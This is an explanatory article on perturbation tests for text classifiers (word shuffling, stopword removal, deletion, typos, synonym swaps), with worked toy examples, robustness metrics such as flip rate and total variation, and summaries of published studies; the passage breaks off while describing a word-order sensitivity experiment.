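# Testing how far text classifiers rely on surface words: shuffling, stopword removal, deletion, typos and synonyms

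## What a perturbation test asks of a text classifier

A perturbation test is a way to find out which parts of a text a classifier relies on. The tester edits each ordinary text by a fixed rule, such as shuffling its words, and records how much the classifier's predictions change. The rule does not depend on the classifier's answers, whereas an adversarial attack searches for an edit to each input that makes the classifier fail.

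Text classifiers sort text into a fixed set of categories. They filter spam, route customers' questions, label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and screen requests to chatbots for harmful content. Their builders usually judge them by accuracy on examples set aside from training, which measures how often the label is right but not how the classifier arrives at it. A review classifier might track what each sentence means, or it might respond to lexical cues, which are words like "awful" that shift the prediction whatever the rest of the sentence means. Both methods give the same label on most reviews, but they can give different labels on other sentences. *ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I am reading the book Happy Days", which expresses no opinion but which a typical sentiment classifier would call positive.

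### From text to label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes. In older systems, a token is a word. Classifiers built on language models mostly use subword tokens, which keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces. *Tokenization algorithms*, a page in Hugging Face's model library documentation, gives the example of "annoyingly", which may become "annoying" and "ly".

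The classifier computes a score from the tokens, often a probability for each label, and a threshold turns the score into a label. For two-label problems, the usual threshold is a probability of 0.5, or 0 if the score is a raw sum, according to *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a chapter in the guide to scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Operators can change the threshold. Doctors screening for tumours, for example, may want an alarm at a much lower probability, because a missed cancer does more harm than an extra test.

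The threshold matters for perturbation tests because an edit can lower a probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it. Testers therefore track both the mean absolute change in score, which is the average size of the change regardless of direction, and the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose label changes.

The simplest kind of classifier is a bag-of-words model, which uses only the number of times each known word occurs in a text, not the words' positions. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" Both produce identical counts, so no classifier working from those counts can distinguish the statement from the question. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well distinguishes these two sentences, since only the question contains the pair "is this".

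Many text-processing systems also remove stopwords, very frequent words such as "the" and "and" that supposedly carry little information about content. There is no agreed list. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) compared 52 English lists, ranging from 24 to 988 words, in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*. They found that most of the lists include "not", even though that word is informative when classifying opinions.

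### Five edits on one sentence

Each of the five standard edits changes something different in a short review such as "The film was not good, it was bad."

Shuffling keeps every word but puts the words in random order, for instance "bad was the it good film not was". Stopword removal deletes every word on a chosen list. The English list from Snowball, a project that publishes language tools for search software, includes "the", "was", "it" and "not", so the review becomes "film good bad". Random deletion drops words regardless of what they are. If it drops the first "was" and "bad", the review becomes "The film not good, it was".

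The other two edits keep the sentence's structure intact. A typo swaps two neighbouring letters, turning "good" into "godo", and synonym replacement changes "bad" to "poor". A human reader takes the same opinion from the edited sentence as from the original, but the classifier now receives a string or word that may be rare in its training data or absent from it.

### Two toy classifiers, worked by hand

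Suppose an adding classifier has learned three word weights: +2 for "good", −3 for "bad" and −1 for "poor". Every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds the results, and labels the text positive if the total exceeds 0. The review scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier correctly labels it negative.

A negation classifier uses the same weights but reverses the sign of the word directly after "not". "Not good" then contributes −2 and "bad" contributes −3, so the review scores −5, which is also negative and correct.

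*Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment in film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, used a similar rule. It tagged every word between a negation such as "not" or "isn't" and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" and "good after not" became separate features with separate weights. The toy rule covers only the word right after "not", so it misses the "good" in "not very good".

Shuffling doesn't change the word counts, and the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. The review's eight words ("was" occurs twice) have 20,160 distinct orders, and the adding classifier scores each one −1.

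For the negation classifier everything hangs on which word lands after "not". In a random order each of the other seven words has a one-in-eight chance of landing there, and in the remaining eighth of cases "not" comes last. So:

- with probability 1/8 "good" follows "not", and the score stays at −5;
- with probability 1/8 "bad" follows "not", and the score is 3 + 2 = +5;
- with probability 6/8 neither does, the rule has nothing to reverse, and the score is −1.

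One shuffle in eight flips the label, and the score changes by an average of 0 × 1/8 + 10 × 1/8 + 4 × 6/8 = 4.25 points. For the adding classifier, both figures are zero for every sentence.

One of the 20,160 orders is an ordinary English sentence: "The film was not bad, it was good." The negation classifier scores it +5. The adding classifier scores it −1, so it labels this favourable review negative. It classified the original correctly only because "bad" weighs more than "good".

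| Version of the review | Adding classifier | Negation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, negative | −5, negative |
| Shuffled, "not" before "was" | −1, negative | −1, negative |
| Shuffled, "not" before "bad" | −1, negative | +5, positive |
| Stopwords removed | −1, negative | −1, negative |
| First "was" and "bad" deleted | +2, positive | −2, negative |
| "good" misspelt as "godo" | −3, negative | −3, negative |
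| "bad" replaced by "poor" | +1, positive | −3, negative |

Removing stopwords doesn't affect the adding classifier, because those words have zero weight in its sum, but it removes the one small word that the negation classifier depends on. The typo changes the output of both classifiers. A plain bag-of-words model ignores any word absent from its training texts, according to scikit-learn, so misspelling "good" has the same effect as deleting it. Models with subword tokens keep the misspelt word but may split it into unfamiliar pieces.

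Two such classifiers may have almost the same accuracy on an ordinary test set. Pang and colleagues reported that removing their negation tag lowered accuracy only negligibly on average. Their best result, 82.9% on a balanced set of reviews, came from recording which single words were present, and adding word pairs gave 82.7%. When a review contains many opinion words, a single "not" seldom determines whether it is positive or negative. Learning the negation rule therefore does little to improve a classifier's fit to such data, and a test set drawn from the same data is unlikely to reveal that the rule is missing.

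### When a prediction should hold and when it should move

The synonym row and the shuffle rows of the table need opposite interpretations, and most mistakes in reading perturbation tests probably start with confusing the two.

Replacing "bad" with "poor" preserves a text's meaning and therefore its correct label. A good classifier should keep its prediction, so the adding classifier's jump from negative to positive is a fault. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this expectation into language processing as the "invariance test" in *Beyond Accuracy*. The test is part of CheckList, their method for testing a model using only its inputs and outputs. They took the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs of a program relate to each other instead of comparing either with a known right answer. The test can therefore run on unlabelled texts. When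 they swapped two neighbouring characters in tweets about airlines, three commercial sentiment services and two research models failed on 3.8% to 10.4% of cases.

CheckList also includes directional tests, in which the edit should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. It also includes sets of simple sentences with known labels, some of which test for the difference between the two toy classifiers. On reviews of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial services failed at least 90% of the time. A research model built on BERT, a widely used language model, failed 84.8% of the time despite 92.7% accuracy on its benchmark. A second, built on BERT's successor RoBERTa, failed 7.2% of the time.

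Whether an edit preserves meaning has to be tested. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, asked 20 people to compare edited texts with their originals. For typos and a few other light edits, such as repeating a word or changing a verb's tense, participants judged that 94% of the edited texts were understandable and meant the same. For a group made up of word deletion, synonym replacement, added or removed negation and changed word order, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. The 39% pools four different edits, so it isn't a figure for synonyms alone, but automatic synonym replacement clearly can go wrong. One substitution in the study turned a question about the diameter of a golf ball into one about "the diam of a golf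 game ball", and misclassifying a text like that is only weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

The amount of editing matters too. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) used synonym replacement, random swaps and random deletion to produce extra training sentences, each with its original label. Changing about a tenth of the words helped the classifiers. Deleting up to half of the words did severe harm, and the benefit of swaps declined once they affected 30% or more of the words. Wei and Zou remark that swapping this many words is close to a full shuffle. Deletion can therefore be destructive or harmless depending on the amount, which a tester has to state.

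Shuffling the whole text or deleting much of it is a destructive edit, meaning one that deliberately removes information. The correct label then depends on what was lost. If deletion removes "was" and "bad" from the review, the remaining "The film not good, it was" still reads as a complaint, so the label should stay the same. If it removes "not" and "bad", the review becomes "The film was good, it was", and a classifier that still predicted "negative" would be wrong.

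A fully shuffled text often has no correct label. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, by Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), crowd workers judged 94% of shuffled sentences incomprehensible, against 8% of the originals. The researchers think a reliable model should respond to such input by picking a label more or less at random, with low confidence. But RoBERTa, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, kept its answer for 79% of shuffled inputs, where chance agreement would be 33%. In one case, the researchers alphabetically sorted the words of the second sentence, "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", and the model still predicted that it followed from the first, with probability 0.97 instead of 0.99.

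Here, an unchanged prediction is the warning sign. If a model gives the same answer whether or not the words form a sentence, that answer cannot depend much on sentence structure and probably depends on the words themselves.

Requiring a classifier to guess at random on shuffled text seems too strict for some tasks. Shuffling keeps all the words, and in film reviews the words alone convey much of the opinion, as the 82.9% accuracy reported by Pang and colleagues suggests. A person forced to label a scrambled review full of "boring" and "waste" would say "negative" and would usually be right. Taware and colleagues accept a similar guess from a banking chatbot that receives "bank balance my what is", since a request for the balance is the closest available label. They object to the high probability that classifiers assign to the guess. Whether one sentence follows from another depends much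 more on how the words fit together, so for that task it is harder to justify an answer that stays the same after shuffling.

The suspected fault is a form of shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its stock example is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach because it has learned to detect grass. In text, lexical cues can be shortcuts of the same kind, and shuffling a sentence is a crude way to keep those cues while removing the meaning carried by word order.

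## Setting up the test and measuring the change

To run a perturbation test, the tester must choose the texts, the strength of the edit, the number of random versions of each text and the measure of change. These choices can affect the result as much as the edit does, so it is best to fix them in advance. A tester who tries four strengths and three thresholds gets twelve results, and can reach very different conclusions depending on which one they report.

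### Which texts to use

The texts should resemble what the classifier will meet in use. They need correct labels only if the tester also wants to measure accuracy.

A tester can edit every text or only those that the classifier got right at first. The second option avoids texts that were already misclassified, where a change is hard to interpret. But accuracy then starts at 100% and can only fall, so if an edit makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the test counts only the ten new errors. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some texts are also selected because it got them right by chance, and accuracy on those texts would drop in a second run even without an edit.

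It is usually better to keep all the texts and then split the flips by whether the model's first prediction was right. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment that challenges language models' answers and counts how often the models change them, defines separate flip rates for all items, for items the model first got right, and for items it first got wrong.

### How much of each text to edit

Edits with the same name can differ in strength. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies small edits to benchmark questions for language models. Its default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of selection, while its setting for splitting and merging words uses 30%. Another study might use "typos" to mean one swapped pair of letters per text.

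When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of edits per question, accuracy fell fairly steadily with typos. Extra spaces and new lines had little effect at any number, while added quotation marks did more harm at high numbers. The ranking of two kinds of edit can therefore reverse depending on how many edits are made. Testing three or four levels, say 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the words, takes little extra work and shows how accuracy changes as the number of edits grows.

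The strength of an edit should normally be set as a share of the words, because three typos can affect half the words in a six-word tweet but only 1% of those in a 300-word review. Very short texts need a rounding rule, since 10% of six words is less than one word. The tester should also record the share of words actually changed, which can differ from the setting.

### Draws and seeds

A random edit can produce many versions of the same text. The negation classifier from the toy example changes its label on one in eight shuffles of the review. A single shuffle will most likely leave the label unchanged, and even ten shuffles will all leave it unchanged about a quarter of the time.

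Extra draws matter less when the aim is an average over many texts. Suppose the expected change has variance V across texts, and the change has variance W across draws of the same text. With N texts and R draws each, the standard error of the mean (the typical size of its sampling error) is √((V + W/R)/N). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same relation for repeated answers to benchmark questions.

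More draws per text shrink only the W term. If V and W are both 0.01 and there are 200 texts, one draw per text gives a standard error of 0.0100, five draws give 0.0077 and twenty give 0.0072. Using 400 texts with one draw each gives 0.0071 and requires a tenth as many edited texts as twenty draws on each of 200 texts.

The balance changes if draws vary much more than texts do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two language models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers then helps a great deal. A small pilot, perhaps 50 texts with five draws each, gives rough values for V and W. Stopword removal needs only one draw, because a fixed list produces the same edited text each time.

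With several draws, "flip rate" can mean the average over draws or the share of texts whose label changes in at least one draw. The second can only rise as draws are added, so it isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of draws. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-6-luna the same multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. The model's answer changed at least once across the four orders on 34.2% of questions, while its answers under the original order and one other order differed on 21.0% on average. Here, flip rate means the average over draws.

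A seed is the starting number for a random generator, and the same seed with the same code gives the same edits. Each combination of text and draw should have its own seed. If the generator restarts from seed 0 for every text, a typical shuffling routine reorders all texts with the same number of words in the same way, so the draws are less varied than they look. Saving the edited texts is safer than relying on seeds, because a software update can change what a seed produces. Every classifier in a comparison should receive the same saved texts.

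### The unedited repeat

A plain bag-of-words model gives the same text the same score every time, and a repeat run on unedited texts confirms this in seconds. Language models' scores often vary between runs. A fixed seed controls the random choice of words in their answers, but scores can still differ slightly because servers process several people's requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

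This noise can be as large as the effect under study. Ok and colleagues also asked three OpenAI models every question twice in the same order:

| Model | Answers that changed on repeating the prompt | Answers that changed on reordering the options |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

gpt-6-luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed clearly more answers than asking the same question again. Without the repeat, a reader would have attributed the 21% of its answers that changed to option order. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and acknowledge that they can't separate the model's randomness from the effect of their edits.

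The repeat should cover the same texts as the main test, in the same session. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sampled every model configuration twice before looking for changes caused by further training. On one set of questions, two samples of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Results for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so results for original texts run on Monday and edited texts run on Thursday may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

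Noise tends to cancel in a signed average, but it adds to flips and absolute changes, which cannot fall below zero. Subtracting the repeat's value corrects for this only roughly. Suppose noise moves each score up or down by 0.03 with equal chance. If an edit has no effect, the absolute change is 0.03, and subtracting the repeat's 0.03 correctly gives zero. If an edit lowers every score by 0.10, the absolute changes are 0.07 and 0.13, which average 0.10, and subtraction wrongly reduces that to 0.07. Reporting the values for the edit and the repeat side by side avoids this problem.

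Miller advises against setting a language model's temperature to zero to remove noise, unless the model will run that way in use, because doing so changes the system under test. At temperature zero, the model always chooses its most probable word, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "yes" both produce the same answer. If the interface provides the probability of the answer word, using it directly removes the sampling noise and preserves the difference between 0.51 and 0.99.

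*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a more formal check for a single important text. The tester collects several answers to the original and several to one edited version, then measures how far the two groups differ. The tester then pools the answers, repeatedly splits them into two groups at random, and measures the difference each time. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, noise is unlikely to explain the real difference. The check applies only to that one edited version, so it doesn't measure the effect of shuffling the text in general.

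### Four averages

Let f(xᵢ) be the classifier's score for original text i and f(xᵢᵣ) its score for draw r of the edit. With two labels, the score should always be the probability of the same label, say "positive", even when the other label wins. The change is dᵢᵣ = f(xᵢᵣ) − f(xᵢ). With N texts and R draws each:

- mean signed change = (1/NR) Σᵢ Σᵣ dᵢᵣ
- mean absolute change = (1/NR) Σᵢ Σᵣ |dᵢᵣ|
- flip rate = the number of pairs (i, r) whose edited label differs from the original label, divided by NR
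- accuracy drop = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the edited texts, averaged over draws

The absolute value of each change has to come before averaging. If two draws move a score from 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.90, the average score is still 0.80, although each draw moved it by 0.10.

Take four texts with one draw each. A true label of 1 means positive, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Text | True label | Original score | Edited score | Change | Change in log-odds |
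|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | −1.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +1.35 |

The changes sum to −0.25, so the mean signed change is −0.0625. Their absolute values sum to 0.65, so the mean absolute change is 0.1625. The signed figure is much smaller because D's rise offsets part of the falls. Only C crosses the threshold, so the flip rate is 25%.

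C was also the classifier's only mistake, so the edit raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, an accuracy drop of −25 points. The edit moved every score towards the middle, and one of those moves happened to correct an error, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the classifier read the edited texts better. A tester who had kept only the texts the classifier got right at first would have dropped C and reported no flips.

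With two labels, every flip either breaks a correct answer or repairs a wrong one. The flip rate counts breaks plus repairs, while the accuracy drop counts breaks minus repairs. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses this split for language models, where compression repairs some answers and breaks others. With more than two labels, a wrong answer can also change to another wrong answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) doesn't count those changes as flips, so published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

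If a text's label changes after an edit, the classifier must have misclassified it in at least one of the two runs, so accuracy limits the flip rate. A classifier that is 95% accurate both before and after an edit can't have a flip rate above 10%. A low flip rate in a very accurate classifier is therefore partly a result of its accuracy.

### How the threshold changes the result

The same eight scores give quite different results at other thresholds:

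| Threshold | Texts that flip | Flip rate | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | D | 25% | 75%, then 50% |
| 0.50 | C | 25% | 75%, then 100% |
| 0.58 | B and C | 50% | 75%, then 75% |
| 0.70 | B | 25% | 100%, then 75% |
| 0.85 | none | 0% | 75%, then 75% |

At 0.58, half of the labels change but accuracy stays the same, because the edit makes B wrong and C right. At 0.85, no labels change, so accuracy also stays the same.

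A text's label flips when the threshold lies between its original and edited scores. The flip rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore equals the mean absolute change in score, here 0.1625. The mean absolute change summarises how far scores move without depending on one threshold, while the flip rate measures the share of labels that change at the threshold the operator uses.

Flips come mostly from texts on which the classifier was already undecided. In the open models that Ok and colleagues tested, the gap between the two most probable options predicted well which questions would flip. Typically, when a random question that flipped was paired with a random one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Two classifiers can therefore react equally strongly to an edit and still have different flip rates, because one has more scores near its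 threshold.

### Saturation

An edit that lowers a score from 0.999 to 0.95 changes the probability by only 0.049, but the odds of the positive label fall from 999:1 to 19:1. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), show this larger change, falling by almost 4, from 6.91 to 2.94. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is three times as large in probability but only 0.61 in log-odds.

The function that turns a classifier's raw score into a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. With two labels, a small shift δ in the raw score changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.001δ when p is 0.999. An overconfident classifier can therefore look stable even when an edit removes most of its evidence.

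Numerical noise follows the same curve. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times through several language models while varying the batch size. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The probabilities that are easiest to flip are therefore also the noisiest, which is another reason to run the repeat on the same texts.

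In log-odds, by contrast, a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a large change (2.3), though it rarely matters to anyone using the classifier. Log-odds are also infinite if the software rounds a probability to exactly 1. They are better for measuring how much the classifier's evidence changed, while probability is better for measuring practical effects.

### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

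An influential set of measures comes from work on bias. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced a pronoun in online comments with the names of controversial public figures. They expected a good model's score to stay much the same whichever name appeared, except in sentences such as "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should score differently.

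Their score sensitivity is the mean signed change in score for one name. Score deviation is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the names, averaged over sentences. Score range is the highest score minus the lowest, averaged in the same way. In a shuffling test, random shuffles replace the names. If text B originally scores 0.80 and three shuffles of it score 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, its mean signed change is −0.25, its deviation is 0.16 and its range is 0.40. The range tends to grow with the number of shuffles, so the deviation is easier to compare between studies.

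Label distance is the Jaccard distance between the set of texts labelled positive before the edit and the set labelled positive afterwards. It equals 1 minus the ratio of texts in both sets to texts in at least one. In the worked example, the sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B}, so the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, while the flip rate is 1/4.

Flip rate and label distance can differ widely when positives are rare. Adding 96 texts that stay negative lowers the flip rate to 1% but leaves the label distance at 1/3, because label distance ignores texts that are negative both before and after the change. This makes it useful for classifiers that detect something uncommon, such as toxic comments. When very few texts are positive, however, a single flip can change it greatly.

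Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity model and a sentiment model on 1,000 comments from each of four collections. On the Reddit comments, individual names changed the average toxicity score only slightly, from a decrease of almost 0.02 to an increase of just over 0.03. Yet the label distance ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold, because a small average shift can still change the labels of many comments that score near the threshold.

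They also judged the sentiment model much more sensitive than the toxicity model, with score deviations of 0.070 to 0.083 against 0.022 to 0.025. However, sentiment scores ran from −1 to +1, and toxicity scores from 0 to 1. If the sentiment deviations are halved to allow for the wider scale, the sentiment model is still more sensitive, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of roughly 3.

### More than two classes

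With three or more labels, tracking only the top label's probability can miss changes among the others. For example, if an edit changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the top label's probability stays the same even though the second and third labels have swapped ranks.

Total variation distance measures the change across all the labels. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of label k before and after the edit. Here it is 0.2. With two labels it equals the absolute change in score, so it extends the mean absolute change to more than two labels.

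Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is common in work on language models but harder to interpret. For the edit above it is 0.22. A different edit, to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, has the same total variation of 0.2 and, unlike the first, changes the winning label, but its divergence is only 0.09. The divergence also changes if p and q are swapped, and it is infinite when an edited probability is zero where the original was not. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing p and q with their average. Rauba and colleagues chose it because it is symmetric and bounded.

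Some evidence suggests that total variation also follows flips more closely than Kullback–Leibler divergence does. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of next-word choices that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, while the relation between flips and Kullback–Leibler divergence varied fourfold across models and text collections. Felicio altered the models, not the text, so the ratio may not hold for edited inputs. The result still favours using total variation as the default measure and reporting the flip rate beside it.

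### Confidence intervals

Results from different random versions of the same text are not independent. Suppose a tester shuffles each of 100 texts 20 times, and the predicted label flips every time for ten texts and never for the other 90, giving a flip rate of 10%. The correct 95% interval is about ±5.9 percentage points, because the tester has only 100 independent texts. Treating all 2,000 results as independent would give an interval of about ±1.3 points, which is too narrow.

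The remedy is to resample texts:

1. Average all the draws for each text, so that every text contributes one number.
2. Pick N texts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and compute the overall average.
3. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

If several texts come from one document or template, the tester should resample whole documents or templates. Kaplan likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes a correction for this kind of grouping. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping gave a standard error about three times the naive one.

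Each edited text should be compared with its own original, because differences in difficulty between texts then largely cancel, which narrows the interval without requiring more data. The noise check should be paired in the same way. For each text, the tester subtracts the repeat run's flip (1 if the label changed, 0 if it didn't) from the edit's average flip, then resamples those differences. If the interval stays above zero, the edit changes more labels than rerunning the model does.

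A report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. The standard error in the shuffling example is 3 points, so that test would often miss a true change smaller than about 8 points. Halving that threshold takes four times as many texts.

### perturber: the same edits for everyone

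In *perturber* (2026), Tran, a researcher at IBM, describes a tool that makes edits reproducible across studies. The October 2026 public version offers 68 edits. A user supplies a text, the name of an edit, its settings and a seed, and receives one edited text. The rule-based edits gave identical results over 20 repeats with each of five seeds. Edits that use a language model to rewrite a text may give different results each time, so testers should save their output.

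A fixed random seed makes an edit repeatable but doesn't show that it preserves meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. A judge will approve a text that has hardly changed, so a high approval rate is informative only when the edit visibly changed the text. Tran therefore also measured edit distance, which reflects how many characters differ.

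The judge approved every pair for changes in formatting, padding and conventions such as quotation style. It approved 74% for word-level edits, which include typos, synonyms and stopword removal. Edits that Tran had marked as changing the content averaged 15% approval, so the judge could tell the difference. But all the pairs came from only six original inputs, too few to certify any single edit. A tester would need to repeat the check on their own texts, ideally with some human judgements.

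One of the edits swaps easily confused words, such as "of" and "off". Tran applied it to 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions. But around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, a net loss of ten means that about thirty went from right to wrong and about twenty from wrong to right. Tran ranked fixed answer options by the model's probabilities, so random sampling of words can't explain the changes, although small numerical differences could account for some.

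## Shuffling the words

A shuffling test starts with a rule for reordering the words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, used a procedure that is easy to copy:

1. Set the final punctuation mark aside and split the sentence at its spaces.
2. Group the words into consecutive chunks of one, two or three words.
3. Join the chunks in a random order and put the final mark back.
4. If the result is the same as the original, draw again.

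Their example is a question from Quora, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" Shuffling single words gave "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?", and shuffling pairs gave "smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can?" The last step needs a safeguard, because shuffling can't change a one-word text, so the program would redraw forever. Pham and colleagues used only sentences of more than three tokens.

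Splitting at spaces leaves some traces of the old order. In the toy review, "good," keeps its comma after shuffling, and the capital letter in "The" still marks the word that came first. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, avoided this by lowercasing the text and deleting punctuation before they shuffled. Because this is a second edit, a tester who does the same should compare the shuffled text with an unshuffled copy that has also lost its capitals and punctuation.

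### How much order survives

When a text of n different words is shuffled at random, two neighbouring words stay together in the same order with probability 1/n. In the eight-word toy review, "good" therefore had a one-in-eight chance of still following "not". On average, shuffling keeps a fifth of the neighbouring pairs in a five-word text but only a fiftieth in a 50-word text, so it disrupts short texts less.

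Shuffling longer chunks keeps more neighbouring words together. In an 18-word sentence, shuffling single words keeps about 6% of neighbouring pairs intact, shuffling two-word chunks keeps 58%, and shuffling three-word chunks keeps 75%. If a prediction changes when single words are shuffled but not when three-word chunks are, the classifier probably relies on short phrases such as "not good" rather than on the structure of the whole sentence.

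*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) used a more finely adjustable shuffle called the Mallows model. It gives each word order a probability proportional to e^(−θd), where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original and θ is a setting chosen by the tester. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and larger values favour orders closer to the original. For "the robot paints the cat" at θ = 1, the original order comes up about 20% of the time, and "robot the paints cat the", which is two swaps away, about 3%.

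A shuffling test should measure changes in the classifier's output. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) instead compares averages of a model's internal vectors for original and shuffled text. As the shuffled blocks shrank from eight words to one, the similarity of BERT's averages fell from 0.890 to 0.724, but RoBERTa's averages changed less. Averaging over positions can hide differences in word order, so a small change in the averages is weak evidence that a classifier built on the model ignores order.

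### Whole words or subword tokens

A tester can shuffle a text before or after the classifier splits it into subword tokens. Mayer Martins and colleagues give the example of the Czech word "maluje" ("paints"), which a tokenizer might split into "ma" and "luje". Shuffling whole words keeps these pieces together, while shuffling tokens separates them and so destroys the word as well as the word order.

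They trained small language models on shuffled text in ten European languages and measured surprisal, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Shuffling tokens gave higher surprisal than shuffling words. The gap was widest for Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to split into more tokens. A token shuffle would therefore make a classifier for Finnish look more dependent on order than one for English, even if the two used order equally. To test reliance on word order, the tester should shuffle the words before the classifier's tokenizer splits them.

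Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that even then, the shuffled text keeps some information about word order. They examined versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on shuffled sentences. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words. The versions pretrained on shuffled sentences had done almost as well as the ordinary one on common benchmarks, which seemed to suggest that word order hardly mattered in pretraining.

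Abdou and colleagues took pairs of words from normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to tell which word came first from RoBERTa's internal vectors. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for ordinary RoBERTa, 72% for a version pretrained on shuffled words, and 50% (chance) for a version with no position signal. The version pretrained on shuffled words had therefore still learned something about normal word order.

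The model gained some of this knowledge because the words were shuffled before they were split into subwords. The pieces of each word stayed next to each other in the right order, so the model could learn that neighbours belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. When Abdou and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after the split, the models still learned some of this, but less. They attribute the remaining knowledge to sentence length, since some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. To check this, they built artificial text by drawing words at random. A model trained on it learned about position only when short and long sentences drew from different mixes of words.

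These results concern training on shuffled text. A classifier that is only tested on shuffled text can't learn from the word pairs that survive shuffling, but it can still use any that resemble patterns it has already learned. Its predictions may hold up better on short texts, which is worth checking because a larger share of word pairs survives in them.

### The word-order sensitivity score

Pham and colleagues applied their shuffle to GLUE, then the standard set of English language-understanding tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned three pretrained models by training them further on labelled examples. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. All three are now several generations old, but the experiment's design is still a useful template.

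For each classifier, they kept only the examples it had labelled correctly, then randomly discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal. For RoBERTa, this left 804 film-review sentences from the sentiment task SST-2 and 308 sentences from CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. They shuffled one sentence per example and left any other text unchanged, such as the second question in a task that compares two questions. They repeated this with ten random seeds and averaged the results over the three models.

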